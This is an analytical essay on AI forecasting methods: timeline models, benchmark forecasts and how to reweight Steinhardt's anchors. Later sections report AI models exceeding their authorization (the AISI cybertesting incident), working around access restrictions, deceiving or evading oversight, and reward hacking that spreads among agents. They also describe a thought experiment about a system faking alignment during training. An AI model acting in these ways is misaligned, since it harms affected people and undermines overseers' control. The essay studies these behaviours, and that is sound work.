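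Cotra had said openly that this was her weakest estimate, but the model didn't reflect her doubts. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had pointed out that it used single values for algorithmic progress and hardware prices where it should have used ranges, which made it overconfident. With growth of 10.7 times a year, the chance of transformative AI by 2031 would have been about 50%, compared with 10% in Cotra's published forecast. If she had given that growth rate a 20% chance and kept her published forecast for the other 80%, the combined probability would have been 18%, nearly double her figure. Weighting the six anchors expressed uncertainty about only one part of the problem and left out uncertainty about this shared input.

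Davidson's 2023 model extends Cotra's by including the way AI speeds up AI research. Alexander says that putting Epoch AI's measurements into this model moves its forecast to 2030. In Crox's work, the growth figures alone move it only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, an estimate he describes as hard to base on data.

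### Was the method vindicated?

Alexander finds the outcome encouraging for forecasting, because correcting one or two inputs would have produced a remarkably good forecast. He credits Cotra with seeing that computation would drive progress and with roughly predicting the growth in spending. He also thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, although the new kind of AI that Yudkowsky predicted hasn't appeared. Yudkowsky argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better before 2050, and Alexander thinks the first is happening.

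A published rebuttal disputes most of this. It compares the forecast to estimating the number of car dealerships in a country by multiplying five guesses. If each guess is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of less than five. But this works only if every guess has some connection to reality, and according to the rebuttal, the computation done by ancient worms has none. If an economist gave some probability to infinite growth and some to the end of the world, the forecasts in between would not inspire confidence, even if the two extremes canceled out.

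That is a fair criticism of the evolution anchor, and of treating canceling errors as evidence of a good method. It is less convincing as an explanation of what went wrong, since removing the evolution anchor would have barely changed the date. The rebuttal also argues that Alexander overlooks a real change of method. Since 2024, models have improved partly by using more computation while answering, which Cotra's model left out. One reply is that this gave perhaps two years of extra progress and then became expensive, so it didn't change the longer trend. Nobody has separated the effects well enough to tell.

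In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a correction from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, to another of Cotra's inputs, the efficiency of 2020 algorithms compared with the brain. She estimated that they were about 300 times less efficient, give or take a factor of ten, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Such comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. This lends some support to Yudkowsky's complaint about forecasts that always point thirty years ahead, because if the estimated gap doesn't shrink as algorithms improve, part of the forecast moves later with each passing year.

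Another reader, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, suspected that social pressure at Open Philanthropy had pushed several of its reports toward later dates, but admitted that this is hard to test. Cotra's decision to assume slower algorithmic progress than had been measured is consistent with both this suspicion and her stated reason, that progress would be harder on a transformative task than on a simple benchmark.

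### How newer models weight their parts

Forecasters have since largely replaced biological anchors with measurements of AI systems. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used two methods to estimate when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the coding the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One method extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The other forecast when AI would master a set of research-engineering problems, then added time for it to gain the abilities it would still lack.

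The forecasters didn't average the two methods with fixed weights. Eli Lifland's medians from the two methods were 2027 and 2028, but his overall forecast was 2030, later than either, because he expected that the models had left out things that would cause delays. He did use explicit weights within the first method, giving a 45% chance that the trend would stay exponential, 45% that it would speed up and 10% that it would slow down. These options exclude one another, so it makes sense to treat the weights as probabilities.

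The two methods were less independent than they looked, because the second also used the trend in task length for the remaining step that Lifland expected to take longest. The forecasters later found a mistake in their code that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way. Correcting it moved a median by about nine months.

In December 2025, Lifland and his colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which keeps Cotra's idea of a required amount of effective computation but estimates it from the trend in task length. The group still thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, which was too early, but around 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. The new model put full automation of coding three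 to five years later than the group's previous model had. Most of that shift came from changes to the model, not from new evidence, so these dates depend heavily on the modeler's choices. Three months later, in AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The group returned to weighted anchors in the middle of 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates the required computation separately from task length, AI companies' revenue, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Each author chooses weights for the three, and the model mixes the results. The authors give uplift the most weight because the level needed for full automation is clearer. Nobody knows what task length or revenue would correspond to replacing every programmer. Task length is easier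 to measure, though, and relates more directly to coding than revenue does.

In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo starts from a factor of 2 and estimates when it will reach 20. He assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, while shortening the doubling time to three and a half months removes more than six. The starting factor is also uncertain. Anthropic's employees put it at about 4 in a survey, while one study found between 1.04 and 1.2.

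All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But their agreement supports that date only to the extent that the anchors are independent, and the authors concede that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing beliefs.

The three anchors also share a projection of effective computation, as Cotra's six did. An error in that projection is less of a danger here, because the group fits each anchor to recent progress. If they have underestimated how fast effective computation has been growing, they will also have overestimated how much progress each increase brings, and the two mistakes will largely cancel. A wrong guess about future growth would still move all three dates together. One author notes that the projections dated from the previous December, and that he had since come to expect more spending on computation.

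## Which anchors have predicted AI behaviour best since 2022?

Steinhardt's three main anchors have done well on different questions. People who extended trends in current ML were right that AI would keep improving, but most of them underestimated how fast. Thought experiments drew early attention to AI systems that get around rules to reach a goal. Such systems now exist, though they differ in many ways from the imagined ones. One striking result from November 2026 supports the complex-systems anchor. This record is hard to turn into new weights because almost nobody wrote down in 2022 what probabilities each anchor implied.

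### How an outcome changes the weights

A forecaster who wrote the probabilities down can update the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability estimated from its anchor for what happened and then rescaling. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster used weights of 4:3:2 and estimated the chance of some new failure by 2026 from each anchor, and that the failure then happened.

| Anchor | Weight | Probability of the failure | Product | New share |
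|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current ML | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 17% |
| Complex systems | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 39% |
| Thought experiments | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 43% |

The weight on the current ML anchor falls from 44% to 17% after a single surprising failure. Without the failure, it would have risen only to 54%, because success was at least 50% likely under all three anchors.

A forecaster whose weights measure reliability should adjust them more slowly than this, since a reliable anchor can still miss. Taking the square root of each probability before multiplying would give weights of 29%, 38% and 33%. The square root is an arbitrary choice, and someone with many resolved questions could test which power works best. An anchor that gives no probability should keep its share, while the others divide the rest. Otherwise it would gain weight whenever the others missed, just because nobody had used it to make a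 forecast.

The larger problem is hindsight, because people who know how something turned out tend to think they expected it. Suppose the forecaster remembers the 50% from thought experiments in 2026, but an honest estimate in 2022 would have been 10%. The shares should then be 27%, 60% and 13%, so one misremembered number has more than tripled the share of thought experiments. For most events since 2022, we can only compare what happened with loose descriptions published beforehand.

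### The benchmark forecasts of 2021

Benchmark scores are the main exception. In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group asked 60 to 70 forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score that any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by June 30, 2022, and by the same date in the three following years. The first results came in like this:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for 2022 | Actual |
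|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (adversarial) | Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best MATH score in 2021 had been 6.9%, and the forecasters had expected 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. AI systems nearly reached that score three years early. They did worse than expected only on the adversarial images, which worried Steinhardt because it suggested that abilities were improving faster than safety.

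The anchor is arguably to blame for the miss on MATH. Almost the whole gain came from one system, which its developers announced on the day the forecasts resolved. If they had announced it a day later, the official score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high. A smooth trend doesn't allow for jumps like that, which Steinhardt's argument about emergence would lead one to expect.

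People may also have used the anchor badly. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. Someone who still reasoned from current ML, but looked at how fast scores rise on new benchmarks instead of extending the few scores on MATH, would have given 50% a real chance. The contest also paid only about \$20 per forecaster for each question, and its interface limited how wide a forecast could be. But the low pay and the interface can't be the whole explanation, because Steinhardt had paid the forecasting team Samotsvety about \$2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit, and it put only about a 25% chance on MATH passing 50% even by 2026.

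The second year's results suggest that much of the problem was in how people read the evidence. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he later graded in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The actual scores were near the middle of his forecasts, at the 41st percentile for MATH (69.6%) and the 66th for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give about 74%.

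In another tournament, superforecasters at first gave only a 5% chance that MATH would pass 55% by 2024, because they hadn't taken account of the system that had just reached 50%. AI experts did better, perhaps only because they had heard about it in time. All these people could reason from the same published research, and their forecasts were still far apart. (Steinhardt warns that his own good result rests on two questions.)

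Steinhardt had also listed where he expected the gains on MATH to come from, such as larger models and better prompting. He could easily imagine these adding up to 14 points, and the actual gain was about 18. He had most of the causes right but forgot that larger models usually get more training data too. Breaking a trend into causes like this lets forecasters learn from a miss, because they can see which part was wrong.

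### Why people kept underestimating progress

Most forecasters kept underestimating AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. On a programming benchmark, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% a year before that. The largest miss was on unsolved problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving something like a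 Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd gives two main reasons for the misses. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the new rate and the old one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated how scores rise when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

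The choice of scale can change a forecast a lot. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 5% to 10% in a year. Adding five points a year gives 25% after three more years, extending the log-odds in a straight line gives 51%, and doubling every year gives 80%. All three forecasts use the same anchor, current ML, and the same two scores, so a forecast of 25% attributed to current ML also depends on the forecaster's choice of scale.

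Todd says that correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 made later forecasts more accurate. That supports the view that people misread the trend, but luck played some part. If progress had returned to its old rate in 2025, a forecast halfway between the old and faster rates would have looked wise. Knowing about the faster trend wasn't always enough to forecast well. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes a mid-January 2026 forecast of how long a software task AI could complete. By early March, the forecast already seemed clearly too conservative.

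Extending trends sometimes produces forecasts that are too fast. AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025, assumed very fast progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%, based on data up to July 2026. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of \$38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning at a rate of around \$65 billion.

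These results are a reason to put much wider ranges around trends and to be suspicious of adjustments toward slower progress, which also caused much of the error in Cotra's forecast. They are not a reason to move weight from current ML to the other two anchors, because neither produced a predicted score for MATH or FrontierMath. Benchmarks also measure what AI systems can do, whereas Steinhardt was mainly interested in how they would behave.

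### Did thought experiments see the misbehavior coming?

*ML systems will have weird failure modes* (Steinhardt, 2022), published the same month as Steinhardt's weights, describes a thought experiment about a perfect optimizer whose goal differs from what its trainers reward. If it pursues its own goal during training, training will change it. If it cares enough about the future, its best plan is to do what the trainers reward until training ends, then pursue its own goal. It would therefore look safe in every test and then behave differently in use.

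Steinhardt at first found this "pretty crazy", because the systems he knew couldn't plan ahead or understand their own training. He came to discount that reaction, since both abilities are useful and could emerge. Other objections seemed better to him:

- A system that really wants what its trainers reward would score just as well in training, so the argument doesn't show which kind training will produce.
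- What the trainers reward is usually simpler to learn than how to achieve it. A system might understand the intended goal well before it can make long-term plans.
- Most agents, including people, don't maximize any fixed goal.
- Complicated stories about the future are almost always wrong.

He therefore expected something like the story but with many different details. He thought AI systems would probably have drives, comparable to hunger or curiosity in people, that would lead them to make and follow long-term plans. He also expected more reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. He thought more capable models would do it more and better supervision would reduce it.

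By 2026 there were many cases of misbehavior to compare with this. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they shouldn't have. The company says the cases had minimal impact. A more serious case arose when the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond what the testers had authorized in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and it was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.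 Researchers have also found models deceiving people or evading oversight in some tests, though Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing some of this behavior.

Someone who had thought about perfect optimizers would recognize the pattern, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to get around whatever blocks it. But the optimizer in the story has a goal of its own and patiently waits to pursue it. In a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it didn't believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, though it had seen a willingness to take misaligned actions in order to complete tasks. The company gave a similar explanation for the incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a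 narrow task. The models seem to have cared too much about the job they had been given, which is quite different from secretly wanting another one. (Anthropic is judging its own products here, so it has an interest in the milder explanation.)

Other anchors could also have predicted some of these results. Dario Amodei, Steinhardt and others discussed reward hacking as a practical problem in machine learning in 2016, so a forecaster could have predicted more of it by extending what researchers already knew. The human anchor does well at predicting motivated reasoning, a term from human psychology, and rule-breaking to meet a target, which employees also do.

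Steinhardt's own earlier predictions are just as hard to assign to a single anchor. In Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), he called automated cyberattacks and deceptive machines "logical conclusions of current trends", which sounds like the current ML anchor. His argument is also partly about emergence, which he associates with complex systems, and partly about incentives. He reasoned, as one would about an optimizer, that systems trained on human ratings would have more to gain from deceiving people.

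Frequency also matters. Nine runs in 43 is 21%. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million for closer review because of signs of internet access. The search found only four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In all four, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a setup mistake. An AI that attacks what it believes is a practice target may simply be doing its task, so these incidents give the optimizer story little support.

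The two rates come from very different situations, so a forecaster in 2022 could have been right about one and wrong about the other. Even if the chance of an incident were only one in a million per transcript, 9.2 million transcripts would almost certainly include at least one. The prediction that an AI would break into a real system without permission by 2026 was therefore fairly safe under any anchor that implied capable and widely used agents. Nobody seems to have made the bolder prediction that an AI would exceed its authority in a fifth of test runs.

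Thought experiments have been useful for deciding what to look for, but of very little use for predicting how often it would happen or explaining why. Their weight therefore makes much more sense as a measure of how much attention to give them than as a number to multiply a probability by.

### Cheating that spreads through a group

No successful forecast yet supports Steinhardt's weight of 3 for complex systems. The best candidate so far is a set of 17 experiments on groups of AI agents, with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026).

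Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions were not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if the task couldn't be done as specified. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated anyway. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' code. Among those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

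To see whether cheating would spread further, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbors. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. Nothing in these networks marked any work as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

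That comparison may overstate the influence of neighbors. Some problems are probably easier to cheat on than others, and agents in a network working on one of those would be more likely to cheat even if they didn't influence each other. The experiments in which Vaid controlled what agents saw avoid this problem, and their effects were also large. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 9% to 86% for one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% for another.

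These results appeal to proponents of the complex-systems anchor because testing agents one at a time would have missed the problem. The same models followed the rule when alone but broke it alongside other agents. There are many cases of ecosystems and economies failing even though their parts looked healthy, and researchers had warned before 2022 that interactions between AI systems could cause failures.

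But Vaid's explanation comes from human psychology. People tend to do what they see others in their group doing, especially if the group seems to approve, and Vaid expected language models to have picked this up from human writing. On Steinhardt's list, this success would count towards the human anchor, which has a weight of 0.3. A third explanation uses only the current ML anchor. Researchers have known since 2020 that language models copy solutions they see in their prompt, and a teammate's cheat is working code for a test that can't be passed any other way.

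Some of the experiments help to separate these explanations. The same code spread much more when the record labeled it accepted rather than rejected, which supports the idea that agents respond to approval. Yet most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled rejected. When an AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. This looks more like copying whatever works. Agents working alone also cheated more after seeing a cheat with no author (12 of 60, compared with 4 of 60). Telling them that it came from a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference.

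Whether agents kept cheating also depended heavily on what was still in their context. Agents that continued to a second problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first, and 32% of the time otherwise. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The comparison with organizations fails here because a corrupt company usually stays corrupt when it starts a new project. Copying from the prompt explains the result well.

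The experiments have other limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. To predict the results, an ecologist who understood how networks behave would still have needed to know which model was in them.

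Vaid registered a range for each hypothesis before running each experiment, which nobody did for Steinhardt's anchors. But the preregistered sample sizes relied on rates from earlier experiments, and the ranges probably did too. If so, the only numerical forecasts in this episode came from the current-ML anchor. The results justify keeping a substantial weight on the complex-systems anchor when deciding what to test, but they don't yet show that anyone can get good probabilities from it.

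### Do findings last longer than trends?

Forecasters can also use current ML without extending a score. In another post from early 2022, Steinhardt argued that findings about existing systems often hold for much more capable ones, even after new abilities emerge. He cited the phage group, researchers who helped found molecular biology by studying viruses that infect bacteria, though other biologists thought these viruses too simple to reveal much. Most of the essential findings about bacteria also hold for people, with some changes in detail.

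One reader objected that the phage group already knew a lot about the larger organisms it wanted to explain. Aliens who had only seen bacteria might conclude that the intelligent beings on Earth reproduce by splitting in two. This is a good objection, because researchers can't compare today's AI with the systems they are trying to predict. But they can check whether Steinhardt's three examples from deep learning have held since 2022, as he expected all of them to.

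Adversarial examples, discovered in 2013, were the first. Steinhardt believed that they affected every neural network. People still find inputs that make the latest chatbots ignore their safeguards, and no developer has a complete remedy. One could object that these inputs are usually ordinary text, whereas the original examples were images with changes too small to see. If any input that fools a model counts as an adversarial example, the finding is almost certain to hold.

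The second example was data efficiency. The more good data a model has been trained on in general, the fewer examples it needs to learn something new. This has held up very well. The model that scored 50.3% on MATH in 2022 was trained on 26 billion tokens (word fragments) of extra mathematical text, while the one that scored 69.6% a year later was trained on only about 1.5 billion. In Vaid's experiments, a single example in the record changed how most agents behaved.

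Steinhardt's last example was that neural networks behave sensibly in situations their training didn't cover. He rated them at around 8 on a scale from 0 (completely random) to 10 (exactly as intended). He expected that if a model was good at a task, even weak hints about how it should behave in a new situation would move it toward the intended behaviour.

Work on narrow training is the main challenge to this, because it shows that bad behavior can spread in ways no developer intends. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave much more broadly. Other researchers whom Vaid cites found that models trained to cheat on some tasks also cheat on unrelated ones, and that learning to exploit harmless tasks can lead to worse behavior elsewhere.

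Steinhardt may have been right about how networks generalize to unfamiliar situations but too hopeful about the direction. He thought that a network chooses among a fairly small set of simple patterns, so a little data is enough to select one. A model that goes from one kind of cheating to general misbehavior has picked up a simple, broad pattern from a little data rather than becoming random, but the pattern is a bad one. This reading explains more than the view that he was simply wrong about unfamiliar situations. It also accounts for Vaid's experiments, in which 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a single sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents who didn't read it.

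If this is right, it should be easy to teach a model good behavior and almost as easy to spoil it. Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record in the same experiments is consistent with good behavior being easy to teach.

Steinhardt's 8 out of 10 is harder to judge because he never said how to measure the scale. Claude Mythos 5 stayed within its authority in 34 of the 43 runs by the AI Security Institute, or 79%, which readers could interpret as almost exactly 8 out of 10 or as a disaster. Still, his three findings have held up much better than the 2021 forecasts of MATH scores. Current ML therefore deserves more weight in predictions of what will still be true of AI systems in a few years than its record on benchmarks suggests.

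### What a fair scoring would need

Comparing anchors first requires separate probabilities for each anchor, recorded before the outcome. Annual surveys are a convenient model for collecting them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey that asked people to forecast the year's developments, and the organizers opened a new one for 2026. A similar survey could randomly assign forecasters to anchors, as suggested earlier. Testing Steinhardt's 30% rule would require similar records.

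The questions have to be about rates as well as first occurrences, because almost any behaviour is likely to occur at least once in enough attempts. "In what share of runs on this test will the model exceed its authority?" is much more informative than "Will any model ever exceed its authority?" The anchors also have to imply different answers. Humans, complex systems and current ML all suggest that cheating will spread among agents who can see one another's work, so a question about that alone would barely change the weights. A question about whether the cheating will continue after the agents move to a new problem would be more useful.

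Deciding what counts as a success can also be difficult, even for a concrete prediction. The forecaster at Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, later decided that the prediction had clearly failed, and then found the case more ambiguous. The results also depend on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo's aggregates by category put progress at 58% to 66% of the pace in AI 2027. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. They explain why they prefer the first method, but an organizer should choose one before seeing the results.

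A fair test of the anchors needs many questions. Suppose one anchor gives every event a 30% chance, another gives every event 50%, and half of the events happen. Under Bayes' rule, it takes about 26 independent questions to change the ratio of their weights by a factor of ten. Since 2022 there have been perhaps half a dozen major surprises about how AI systems behave, several of them closely related, and nobody recorded a probability from each anchor for any of them.
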